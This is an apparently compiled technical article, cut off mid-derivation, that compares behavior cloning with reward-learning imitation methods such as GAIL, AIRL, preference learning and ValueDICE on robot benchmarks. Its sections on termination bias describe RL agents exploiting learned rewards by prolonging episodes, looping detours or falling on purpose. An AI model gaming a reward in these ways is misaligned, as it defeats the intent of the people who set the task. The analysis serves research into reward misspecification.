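# Behavior cloning baselines that match reward-learning methods on imitation benchmarks

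## Behavior cloning, reward learning and how they are compared

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from records of another agent, human or artificial, that already has it. The simplest method, behavior cloning (BC), trains the program to predict which action the demonstrator took in each situation, and the program then acts on its own predictions. The main alternative, reward learning, first infers a reward function, a rule that scores how good each action is in each situation, and then trains the program to collect as much of that reward as possible. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference as one between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert behaves that way.

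On many standard tests, behavior cloning (BC), or BC trained on only the better demonstrations, scores about as well as methods that learn a reward. Reward learning ought to do better, because a reward that captures the goal of a task still applies in situations that no demonstration covered, while copied behavior may not. The result matters beyond robotics because developers also train language models on rewards learned from human judgments, and it is easy to mistake a good score for proof that a model has learned what people want.

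### A simulated walker

A common test case is *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot in Gym, a widely used library of test environments. The *state* at each time step is 17 numbers for the robot's height, joint angles and velocities. The *action* is six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the hips, knees and ankles. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from states, usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, written π(a | s). The physics simulator computes the next state from the current state and action, and the policy then chooses the next action.

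An *episode* is one complete run. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, ends the walker's episode after 1,000 steps by default, or sooner if the robot sinks too low or tilts too far. At each step the environment also computes a reward. Gym adds a bonus for staying upright to a term for forward speed, then subtracts a small penalty for effort, equal to 0.001 times the sum of the squared actions. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the episode. A walker that falls at step 50 gets a much lower return than one that walks forward for all 1,000 steps, because it receives no reward after the fall.

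### Copying the actions

To clone a good walker, start with recordings of it: N pairs of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took there. BC adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimize the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action, minimizing this loss also minimizes the squared distance between predicted and recorded torques. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps, which differ from fitting an image classifier only in the data: collect demonstrations, choose a model, choose a loss, and minimize it.

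The BC loss contains no reward, so a harmless error can count the same as one that makes the walker fall. BC also never runs the policy in a simulator during training, so the loss cannot reflect where the policy's own actions lead. Nor does the loss depend on the order of the recorded pairs.

BC also copies bad recordings along with good ones. Filtered behavior cloning addresses this by cloning only the recordings that a return, a success label or a human preference marks as good. The version that Gammelli and colleagues describe ranks the recorded episodes by return and runs BC on the top k percent. It uses reward information only to select the data. It keeps the same loss as BC and doesn't learn a reward function.

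### Learning a reward first

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. It runs the policy, observes the reward, and changes the parameters to make actions that led to more reward more probable. This requires a reward function, and for most real tasks nobody can write down a good one. Reward learning tries to learn one from human data.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. The walker's reward might be a weighted sum of forward speed, torso height and effort, and IRL has to find the weights. Most algorithms start from a guess, change the weights so that the demonstrations earn more reward than the policy's current behavior, and then run RL to improve the policy under the new weights. They repeat these two updates until the process converges. Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations, so each algorithm needs a further rule for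 choosing among them.

Adversarial imitation replaces the hand-picked features with a classifier. The best-known version is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier D(s, a) to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, with values near 1 for the policy's and near 0 for the expert's.
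3. Treat −log D(s, a) as the reward, and take one RL step to increase it.

A pair that the classifier rates at 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.1, and a pair rated at 0.1 gets about 2.3, so the policy moves toward behavior that looks like the expert's. The reward changes as the policy changes. If the policy ever matched the expert exactly, the best possible classifier would output 0.5 for every pair, and the reward would be the same everywhere. Ho and Ermon proposed GAIL to learn a policy more directly, not to find the expert's goals. They asked why anyone should learn a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) when the real aim is to act like the expert.

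Preference-based reward learning can work without demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. Three processes ran in parallel: RL trained the policy on the current reward estimate, people compared clips from the policy's runs, and supervised learning fitted the reward estimate to all the comparisons so far.

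The Bradley-Terry model connects a comparison to a reward. Write R₁ and R₂ for the estimated reward summed over each clip. The model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If one clip totals 3 and the other 1, the probability that a rater prefers the first is about 0.88. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a simpler form, in which each item has a positive strength p and beats another with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Setting p equal to e raised to the reward gives the formula above. Fitting the reward means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. BC uses the same kind of loss, but applies it to a demonstrator's actions instead of people's judgments. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance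 that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better.

All three methods normally let the policy interact with the environment during training, whereas offline reinforcement learning trains it on a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards. The algorithm has to infer from this data alone which actions lead to more reward later. In principle, it can combine the good parts of several mediocre episodes into one good policy, which filtering whole episodes cannot do. The rewards may come from the benchmark or from a reward model fitted to preferences, and in the latter case the whole procedure counts as reward learning.

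### Why cloning was expected to lose

The classical argument against BC is compounding error, which goes back to *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose a cloned walker picks a wrong action with probability e per step in states that the demonstrator visited. A good demonstrator rarely stumbles, so the data contain little about how to recover. One wrong torque can put the clone in a posture that is absent from its data, where its predictions are unreliable. Its next action is then probably wrong too, which takes it even further from the recorded states.

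Over an episode of H steps, the chance that the clone has made at least one mistake by step t is at most e × t. In the worst case, it loses every step from its first mistake onward. Summing the chances over all H steps then bounds the expected loss at e × H(H + 1)/2, which is on the order of e × H². If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be e × H. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as a theorem that if the cost of each step is at most 1, the clone's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most e × H². They add that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of H.

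With e = 0.01 and H = 100, isolated mistakes would cost one step's reward on average. The quadratic bound comes to 100. But if each step is worth at most 1, the whole episode is worth at most 100, and the loss cannot exceed the total return available, so at these values the bound permits anything up to complete failure. A walker that falls at its first mistake and earns nothing afterwards would lose about 37 on average. The quadratic growth is easier to see when mistakes are rarer:

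| Error rate e | Steps H | Each mistake costs one step | First mistake ends all reward | Bound e × H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Doubling the length of the episode from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss of the walker that cannot get up.

One remedy is to collect data where the clone goes wrong. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which runs the learner, has the expert label each state it reaches with the right action, and adds these labels to the training set. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the loss grows roughly linearly with H. However, an expert must be available to label all those states.

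Reward learning seemed to avoid this problem. During RL the policy makes mistakes in the simulator, and the learned reward favors actions that return it to expert-like behavior. Ho and Ermon argue that BC fits single time steps and tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, whereas IRL learns a cost that ranks whole trajectories, so compounding error is not an issue.

The quadratic argument is about the worst case, however. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) traces the H² factor to a learner's inability to recover from a mistake, and proves that in the worst case even a learner that can query the expert does no better than BC. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that for a deterministic expert, the error of BC with the log-probability loss can grow linearly instead of quadratically in H when one set of parameters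 serves all time steps. On several benchmarks, errors hardly compound.

### The benchmark protocol

Comparing imitation methods requires a score, and RL benchmarks provide one in each task's reward. Ho and Ermon compared methods on nine control tasks using a procedure that became standard. They trained an expert by RL on each task's true reward and recorded some of its episodes. They gave each imitation method the recorded states and actions, but not the rewards. They then ran the resulting policies and scored them by the true reward, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. They varied the number of recorded episodes to measure how much data each method needed.

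The same method works for preferences. Christiano and colleagues hid the reward of eight simulated robotics tasks and hired contractors to compare clips. In parallel runs, they replaced the contractors with a synthetic rater that always picked the clip with the higher hidden reward.

This is easy to run and repeat, and it scores every method the same way. It is also rather unusual, because the demonstrator is a neural network that RL trained on the same reward later used for scoring, so it has none of a person's inconsistency or mixed motives. The comparison is also uneven, since BC uses no simulator time during training, while GAIL needed about as much as RL had needed to train the expert from the true reward. The environment can also reveal the task. If an episode ends when the walker falls, that is strong evidence that falling is bad, whatever reward the learner has inferred. Christiano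 and colleagues modified their robotics tasks to keep this kind of information out of the environment.

### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a reward-learning method reaches 0.95 of the expert's return on the walker. People may take that number to support any of three claims:

- the policy performs well;
- the learned reward is the reason it performs well;
- the learned reward captures what the demonstrator wanted.

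The score is good evidence of performance, at least in this simulator and from these starting positions. That is enough for someone who needs a walker for exactly this environment, and they can keep the policy and discard the reward.

A comparison is needed to show that a learned reward caused a method's score. If BC reaches 0.95 from the same recordings, a learned reward was not necessary for that score. A more direct check is a wrong-reward control, which reruns the method with a zero, constant, random or negated reward to see whether the score drops. Beating BC does not show that the reward was responsible, because reward-learning methods usually also practice in a simulator. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* compares BC with several IRL methods and attributes most of IRL's advantage to one part of its objective, matching the distribution of states that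 the expert visits. A method can match that distribution without identifying the expert's goal. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that a low score can mean either that the learned reward is wrong or that RL failed to optimize a good one.

The claim about what the demonstrator wanted is the hardest to support. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes the standard evaluation as learning a reward, training a policy on it and scoring that policy on the known true reward. This tests the reward only through one policy's behavior. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show how much this can miss. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and gets a perfect score. If A is blocked, the agent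 goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

IRL theory contains a version of the same gap. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of bounded size, then a policy whose feature totals are close to the expert's will also have a return close to the expert's. This holds even when the algorithm learns the wrong weights, and therefore the wrong reward. Gammelli and colleagues give a short proof.

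In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from synthetic preferences for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. Training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons raised its own return but lowered the return of the new policies. They suggest this is probably because a well-trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model sees few examples of the clumsy behavior every new policy starts with. They conclude that a method whose reward fails this retraining test does not really learn a reward, and is at most a way of learning a policy from preferences.

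Recovering a reward therefore requires more than producing a policy that scores well. The learned reward has to match the demonstrator's, except for changes that never alter which behavior is best, such as doubling every value. For the walker, the learned reward should still favor the right behavior when a new policy can barely stand, or on a slope the demonstrator never climbed.

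## The MuJoCo comparison that favored adversarial imitation

The best-known experiments in which reward learning beat behavior cloning (BC) come from the paper that introduced GAIL, an adversarial method that rewards a policy for behavior a classifier mistakes for the expert's. Ho and Ermon compared the methods on three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and six robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. GAIL beat BC on most of them, often by a wide margin. Later work found that two features of the setup widened the margin: the demonstrations omitted most of their time steps, and several tasks ended as soon as the robot fell.

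### The original scores

On most of the robot tasks, Ho and Ermon gave each method 4, 11, 18 or 25 episodes from an expert policy. A full episode can last 1,000 steps, but they used only about 50 state-action pairs from each, so four episodes provided about 200 pairs. For BC, they held back 30% of the pairs to decide when to stop training, which left about 140 of the 200 to train on. GAIL used the same expert data but also trained in the simulator, for 25 million steps on tasks such as Hopper, a one-legged robot that moves by jumping.

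The scores below put a random policy at 0 and the expert at 1.

| Task | Episodes | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Hopper | 25 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −0.04 | 1.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Walker2D | 4 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Walker2D | 25 | 0.24 | 1.02 |

With four episodes, BC did no better than random actions on any of the three tasks. With 25, it had nearly caught up on Hopper and was getting close on HalfCheetah. The Walker2D results are odd, because BC scored 0.89 with 11 episodes but only 0.19 with 18. Ho and Ermon mention averaging over several trained policies only for the four simplest tasks, so each BC entry for Walker2D probably reflects a single training run and could vary widely by chance.

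Results on the other tasks varied more. On Humanoid, which has 17 torques to control, GAIL matched the expert with 80 episodes, while BC reached only 0.59 with 240. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, BC did better, scoring 0.82 with four episodes while GAIL scored below the random policy.

### What subsampling does to a clone

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) copied this setup and spelled out the procedure, which is to start at a random step of each trajectory and keep every 20th step. The paper says that the subsampling is meant to make imitation harder, and that BC is competitive with GAIL on full trajectories.

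A hypothetical corridor of ten rooms shows why missing steps hurt BC more. Each room has two doors, one to the next room and one to a pit. A complete recording of a successful walk gives the right door for every room, so a clone trained on it never fails. If the recording keeps only every fifth step, it covers only rooms 5 and 10. The clone has to guess in the other eight rooms and gets through with probability 1 in 2⁸, or about 0.4%.

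GAIL gets the same two state-action pairs, but it can also try the doors in the simulator and so recover the information that subsampling removed. About one random attempt in 16 gets through the first four rooms, and the learner can then produce a pair in room 5 that the classifier rates as the expert's. Reinforcement learning makes the choices that led there more likely, and the same process works for rooms 6 to 9.

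Missing steps matter less in robot control than in the corridor, because neighboring steps resemble each other and a neural network can interpolate between them. For a fixed number of pairs, subsampling even helps, since 1,250 pairs from 25 episodes cover more varied situations than 1,250 consecutive pairs from one or two. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2023) make this point in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* and warn that scores with and without subsampling are not directly comparable. They advise against subsampling because collecting episodes is the bottleneck in practice, which leaves no reason to discard 950 steps of a 1,000-step recording.

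*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) still includes a test that keeps one step in ten, which it calls a widely adopted scenario. The paper's method trains in the simulator, and its average score over four robots falls only slightly, from 99 to 96.

### Complete recordings and equal tuning

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank reimplemented GAIL and five other methods that train a policy by RL on a reward derived from demonstrations. All six used the same modern RL algorithm. The demonstrations were complete expert episodes from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot behavior. For each method, including BC, they ran 30 trials at each data size to find good training settings, then ten fresh runs with the best settings. The table gives the average returns after dropping the highest and lowest quarter of results.

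| Task | BC, 5 episodes | GAIL, 5 episodes | BC, 25 episodes | GAIL, 25 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 588 | 5,439 | 4,698 | 5,558 |
| HalfCheetah | 52 | 11,239 | 5,551 | 11,392 |
| Hopper | 701 | 3,518 | 3,272 | 3,468 |
| Walker2D | 909 | 5,110 | 4,956 | 5,056 |

BC still did poorly with only five complete episodes, so Kostrikov and colleagues' remark about full trajectories should be qualified to say that BC also needs enough episodes. Five complete Hopper episodes contain up to 5,000 state-action pairs, four times as many as Ho and Ermon's 25 subsampled episodes, yet BC scored 701 with the complete episodes and 3,384 with the subsampled ones. The two studies used different experts and settings, so this comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the variety of episodes matters more than the number of pairs.

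With 25 episodes, BC reached 98% of GAIL's return on Walker2D, 94% on Hopper and 85% on Ant, but only 49% on HalfCheetah. The tuning may have lowered some methods' returns a little, since it was aimed at finding one group of settings that avoided a bad result on any of the four robots. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank conclude that GAIL does well at every data size and that BC is a strong baseline when data are plentiful. They recommend always including BC in comparisons, because it is simple and needs no simulator.

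The same experiments give reason to doubt that GAIL's advantage came from its learned reward. AdRIL, one of the six methods, rewards state-action pairs based only on where they came from, without a classifier. It gives a fixed positive reward to pairs from the demonstrations, zero to pairs from the learner's current behavior, and a small negative reward to pairs from its older behavior. This reward therefore contains no general description of the task, yet with 25 episodes AdRIL beat GAIL on Hopper and came within 6% of it on the other three robots.

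Three other methods, DRIL, GMMIL and RED, mostly failed to learn, but the rewards they inferred for the learner's behavior still rose during training, as they would in a successful run. A rising learned reward is therefore poor evidence that imitation is working.

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had successfully trained the original forms of all three in an early version of their code. They suspect the later failures came from switching to an RL algorithm that reuses old experience. If so, a ranking of reward-learning methods can depend on the RL algorithm they use.

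Benchmark scores also poorly distinguish methods that recover a reward from methods that don't. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced AIRL, a variant of GAIL designed to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes. AIRL and GAIL performed almost equally well on standard imitation tasks, and AIRL did much better only on tasks that required transfer to a changed environment.

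The benchmark table of *imitation* (2022), a software library of imitation methods, scales scores so that the expert gets 1. BC scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on five robots, and GAIL scored between 0.88 and 1.01. AIRL did well on three of the robots but scored only 0.09 on Ant and 0.28 on Walker, which shows how much results can vary between implementations of the same method.

The methods still perform differently on harder tasks. With 64 expert episodes, the new adversarial method in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) only matches the best baselines on Hopper and Walker2D but clearly beats both BC and GAIL on Humanoid, which is harder.

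More data does not always help BC either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tests BC on a simulated table game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball. BC fell short of the expert by about 0.015 goals per episode, or one goal in 67 episodes, whether it trained on 80,000 steps or on 5 million. When a collision pushed the peg into a part of the board that the demonstrations didn't cover, the cloned policy could not recover and drifted to the wall. This is the kind of failure expected from compounding errors. The shortfall was small, though, and the cloned network's small size may have limited what it could gain from more data.

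### Half a million agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which of more than 50 design choices affect adversarial imitation. They used five walking or running robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the team kept only every 20th step of each "to make the tasks harder."

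The study mostly compares adversarial methods with each other. It uses behavior cloning only to initialize the policy, which helped very little. The cloned policy was much better than a random one at first, but training soon degraded it because the classifier and the network that predicts future reward both started from random values.

For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues had demonstrations from both people and an RL policy, and the best choices depended on which they used. With RL demonstrations, the classifier usually did better when it saw both states and actions, but with human demonstrations it did better when it saw only states. The best reward formula also differed. People paused before acting and could stop once they considered the task complete, whereas the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues conclude that RL-generated data are a poor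 proxy for human demonstrations, although they had human data for only two tasks. All of Ho and Ermon's demonstrations came from RL policies.

### Rewards that never change sign

The reward formula also matters for a reason that has nothing to do with people. GAIL's classifier outputs D, the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. D lies strictly between 0 and 1, so log D is negative and GAIL's reward, −log D, is positive for every pair, however clumsy the behavior. The other common choice is log(1 − D). Since 1 − D also lies between 0 and 1, this reward is always negative. Both formulas give more reward to pairs that look more like the expert's. (Kostrikov and colleagues define D as the probability that the pair came from the expert, so they write the same two rewards as −log(1 − D) and log D.)

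The sign of the reward matters when an episode can end early. Many implementations treat everything after the last step as having zero reward. The policy therefore gains by prolonging the episode if the reward at every step is positive, and by ending it as soon as possible if the reward is always negative.

If GAIL's classifier has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, per step. When an episode ends if the robot falls, a robot that falls at step 50 collects about 35, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects about 693. RL on this reward therefore trains the robot not to fall, even though the reward contains no information about the expert.

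Kostrikov and colleagues ran a wrong-reward control on Hopper, training a policy on a constant reward instead of the learned one and without any demonstrations. The policy earned a benchmark return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behavior cloning.

The constant reward's score on Hopper is about what the hopper would get by standing still for a whole episode. Gym scores Hopper by the same formula as the walker. According to Gymnasium, the default bonus for staying upright is 1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Standing still throughout therefore scores 1,000, minus at most 3 for effort, since the hopper has three torques of size 1 or less.

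In Hopper, a policy gets a bonus of about 1 for each step it stays upright. This bonus accounts for at most 1,000 of the 3,571 that Ho and Ermon's expert returned, and the rest comes from moving forward. Their BC policy trained on four episodes returned only 51, so unless it moved backward, it fell within about 50 steps. A policy that stood still for the whole episode would have scored about 20 times as much.

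Termination bias explains only part of GAIL's success. With four episodes, GAIL achieved a return of 3,614 on Hopper. A constant reward gives no reason to hop forward, so the classifier must have contributed most of that return. HalfCheetah provides stronger evidence because its episodes always have the same length. GAIL had a large lead there in Ho and Ermon's experiments, and it kept that lead when Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank used complete recordings. Adversarial imitation therefore has a real advantage over BC when there are few demonstrations, but early termination exaggerates it on robots that can fall.

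The large sweep by Orsini and colleagues supports the same reading. In five of their ten combinations of task and dataset, episode length varied and longer episodes went with better behavior. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks when early endings were not corrected for. Orsini and colleagues infer that learning in these cases was "driven to a large extent by the reward bias." The advantage disappeared when they applied the correction.

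### Where the bias does harm

A reward that is always positive causes problems when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2 and back before following the expert's path to the goal.

Suppose the classifier separates these two policies as well as possible. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's steps, so the classifier outputs 0.5 and the reward is log 2, or 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so the classifier gives it a one-in-three chance of coming from the learner, and the reward is log 3, or 1.10. The expert never moves backward, so a backward step has a reward of zero.

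RL usually discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.99 per step. The expert's two steps are worth 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. The four-step detour is worth about 2.44 because it collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice, so the learner earns more by going back and repeating that step than by imitating the expert. The direct route would win at this discount only if the first step were worth less than about 2% of the last one.

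The same thing happened on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block against another, in as few steps as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no correction, GAIL failed completely, even though the demonstrations were not subsampled.

An always-negative reward gives a walking robot an incentive to fall, because falling ends the episode and stops the penalties. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but early in training the classifier easily recognizes the learner's clumsy behavior, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents then commonly end the episode early to avoid more penalties.

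Their correction is to learn a reward for an extra state, called an absorbing state, which the agent is treated as entering when an episode ends and never leaving. The classifier trains on this state in both the expert's and the learner's data and assigns it a reward like any other. If the expert reaches the goal and stops, the classifier rates the absorbing state as expert-like, and finishing earns more reward than circling. If only the learner's episodes end early, the classifier associates the state with the learner, and falling no longer avoids negative rewards. At a discount of 0.99, the absorbing state contributes 99 times its one-step reward, so the correction changes the total reward a great deal. With it, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations.

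A simpler remedy is to make every episode equally long. Any constant reward then gives every policy the same total, so it favors none of them. The imitation library's documentation carries the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful," and such environments have confounded earlier evaluations, according to the paper describing the library. The related *seals* package has tools for converting tasks to a fixed length, according to a reply to the AI Stack Exchange question *why could there be information leak if we do not use fixed horizons*. This remedy requires an upper limit on how long the original task can take.

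### Small tasks that isolate one cause

A robot benchmark mixes many difficulties, so a low score does not show which one caused it. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of tiny tasks that each test one thing. They trained every algorithm for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds, mostly with default settings. The imitation methods also got 500,000 steps of optimal demonstrations, so BC was not short of data. The preference-based method got comparisons based on the true reward.

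Two of the tasks test for termination bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. It should stay in *EarlyTerm+*, where every step earns a reward of 1, and leave in *EarlyTerm−*, where every step earns a reward of −1. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. Some version of GAIL would have looked perfect if they had used only one of these tasks, although its success came from the sign of its reward.

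The preference-based method was erratic on both tasks. It compared segments of equal length, and every step in a task has the same true reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The reward model kept its random initial values, and some runs succeeded by chance.

BC learns no reward and so cannot have a bias of this kind. Its results on the other tasks were either close to the expert's or close to random:

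| Task | What the agent must do | BC | Most other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | Reach the center of a grid and ignore 20 random inputs | Near expert | Mixed |
| LargestSum | Tell which half of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Expert | Below expert |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal on a large grid | Expert | Lower and less stable |
| Parabola | Follow a randomly chosen curve | Near random | Good |
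| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping pairs | Near random | Reasonable, below expert |

*Parabola* isolates compounding error. The agent moves right by 0.05 at each of 20 steps and chooses how far to move up or down, and the reward is the negative squared distance from the curve. The expert starts on the curve and never leaves it, so its action always equals the change in the curve's height over the next step. A clone can fit every demonstration perfectly by learning that rule, but the rule does not depend on the agent's own height, so it never corrects an error. If each action is too high by the same small amount e, the agent is 20e too high after 20 steps. The total penalty is 2,870e², compared with 20e² if every error disappeared after one step. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because none of them shows a return to the curve.

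In *Sort*, BC earned no reward. The task is hard for other methods too, and even RL on the true reward did not always match the expert. Freire and colleagues suggest that BC generalizes less well to new states, while reward learning has a built-in tendency toward goal-directed behavior. This does not fully account for the results, because BC matched the expert in *ProcGoal* even though most starting positions there were new to it. Freire and colleagues note that ProcGoal's states and actions are discrete, which may make generalization easier.

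Other tasks expose weaknesses in reward learning. In *RiskyPath*, the agent can take a safe route to the goal or a shortcut with a 50% chance of a −100 reward. Maximum-entropy IRL, an older method that treats chance outcomes as if the demonstrator could control them, did poorly. In *Branching*, the agent has to make ten correct choices in a row before it gets any reward, and random choices succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. Methods with demonstrations can copy the sequence, but the preference-based method often failed because it has to find the goal by chance before anyone can prefer it.

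*InitShift* reverses that advantage. The agent chooses left or right twice in a tree with four end points. The right branch leads to rewards of −1 and +2, and the left branch to +1 and −1. The expert starts at the top and always goes right twice to collect the +2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where it should go left for +1 instead of right for −1.

The demonstrations contain no information about that choice. Methods that learned a reward for states and actions did worse than random, because the demonstrations included only the action "right" and the learned reward for it was high. Methods whose reward depended only on the state did about as well as chance. Only the preference-based method succeeded, because it could compare the two end points the learner could reach. A better algorithm or more of the same demonstrations would not have closed that gap, because the expert's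 behavior is equally consistent with a reward of +1 or −1 on the left.

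## ValueDICE and regularized cloning from one demonstration

GAIL beats behavior cloning (BC) when demonstrations are scarce, but it also trains in the simulator for millions of steps, while BC uses none. A fairer comparison trains both kinds of method only on the same demonstrations. In 2019, the adversarial method ValueDICE appeared to beat BC in this setting with a single demonstration. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) then found in *Rethinking ValueDice* that BC does about as well with a standard safeguard against overfitting.

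### Matching the expert without new runs

ValueDICE comes from Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy π spends in state s taking action a, with each step weighted by a discount factor γ relative to the one before. Let d^exp(s, a) be the same share for the expert. ValueDICE tries to make the two distributions as similar as possible, which is equivalent to running RL on the reward

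$$r(s,a) = \log \frac{d^{exp}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

A state-action pair that takes up 2% of the expert's time and 1% of the policy's has a reward of log 2, or 0.69. If the shares are swapped, the reward is −0.69.

To estimate d^π, a method normally has to run the current policy again after every update, and this is where GAIL spends its simulator steps. Kostrikov and colleagues avoided these runs with two pieces of algebra. They first used a known identity to write the mismatch between the distributions in terms of a function x(s, a):

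$$-D_{KL}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{exp}) = \min_x \; \log \mathbb{E}_{exp}\left[e^{x(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[x(s,a)\right]$$

The best x is the reward above with its sign reversed, up to a constant. The last term still averages over the policy's own runs. They therefore replaced x(s, a) with the difference ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′), where ν is a new function to learn, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Along a run, the discounted sum of these differences is

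$$(\nu_0 - \gamma\nu_1) + \gamma(\nu_1 - \gamma\nu_2) + \gamma^2(\nu_2 - \gamma\nu_3) + \dots = \nu_0$$

Everything cancels except the value at the first step, so the average over the policy's runs becomes an average over starting states s₀:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\; \log \mathbb{E}_{exp}\left[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\nu(s',a')}\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}\left[\nu(s_0,a_0)\right]$$

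This can be computed from the expert's recordings alone. At the optimum, ν equals the negative of the discounted sum of future rewards, so it works like the value estimate in ordinary RL. ValueDICE therefore learns a reward only implicitly, although one can calculate it from ν.

With one demonstration and access to the simulator, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC on every task except Walker2D. DAC is a more efficient variant of GAIL that introduced absorbing states. BC usually failed to reach the expert's level with one demonstration, but with ten it reached that level too. In an appendix, Kostrikov and colleagues removed the simulator and reported that ValueDICE still outperformed BC from one demonstration.

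### Nothing to learn from outside the recording

Li and colleagues examined the objective in this offline case. Kostrikov and colleagues treat every recorded state as a possible starting state, so with one recording of T steps, the objective's two averages run over only the states in that recording.

The main advantage of matching distributions is that a policy that has drifted off the expert's path should learn to return to it. Kostrikov and colleagues show ValueDICE doing this on a toy ring of states, where the demonstrations cover only three of them. But learning which actions lead back requires data about the other states. The version with a simulator gets this data by mixing the policy's past experience into training. The offline version has only the expert's states, so it loses this advantage.

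The connection to BC is clearest with the discount factor set to zero, which removes the future from the objective. Averaged over the recorded steps, it becomes

$$J(\pi,\nu) = \log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{\nu(s_t,a_t)}\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\left[\nu(s_t,a)\right]$$

Li and colleagues prove that the BC solution is one of the optima if π and ν are tables with a separate entry for each state and action. Assume the expert always takes the same action in a given state. There are then two cases:

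- **The policy sometimes takes another action in a recorded state.** The value ν of that action appears only in the second term, which is subtracted. The minimization over ν can raise it without limit, so J falls toward minus infinity.
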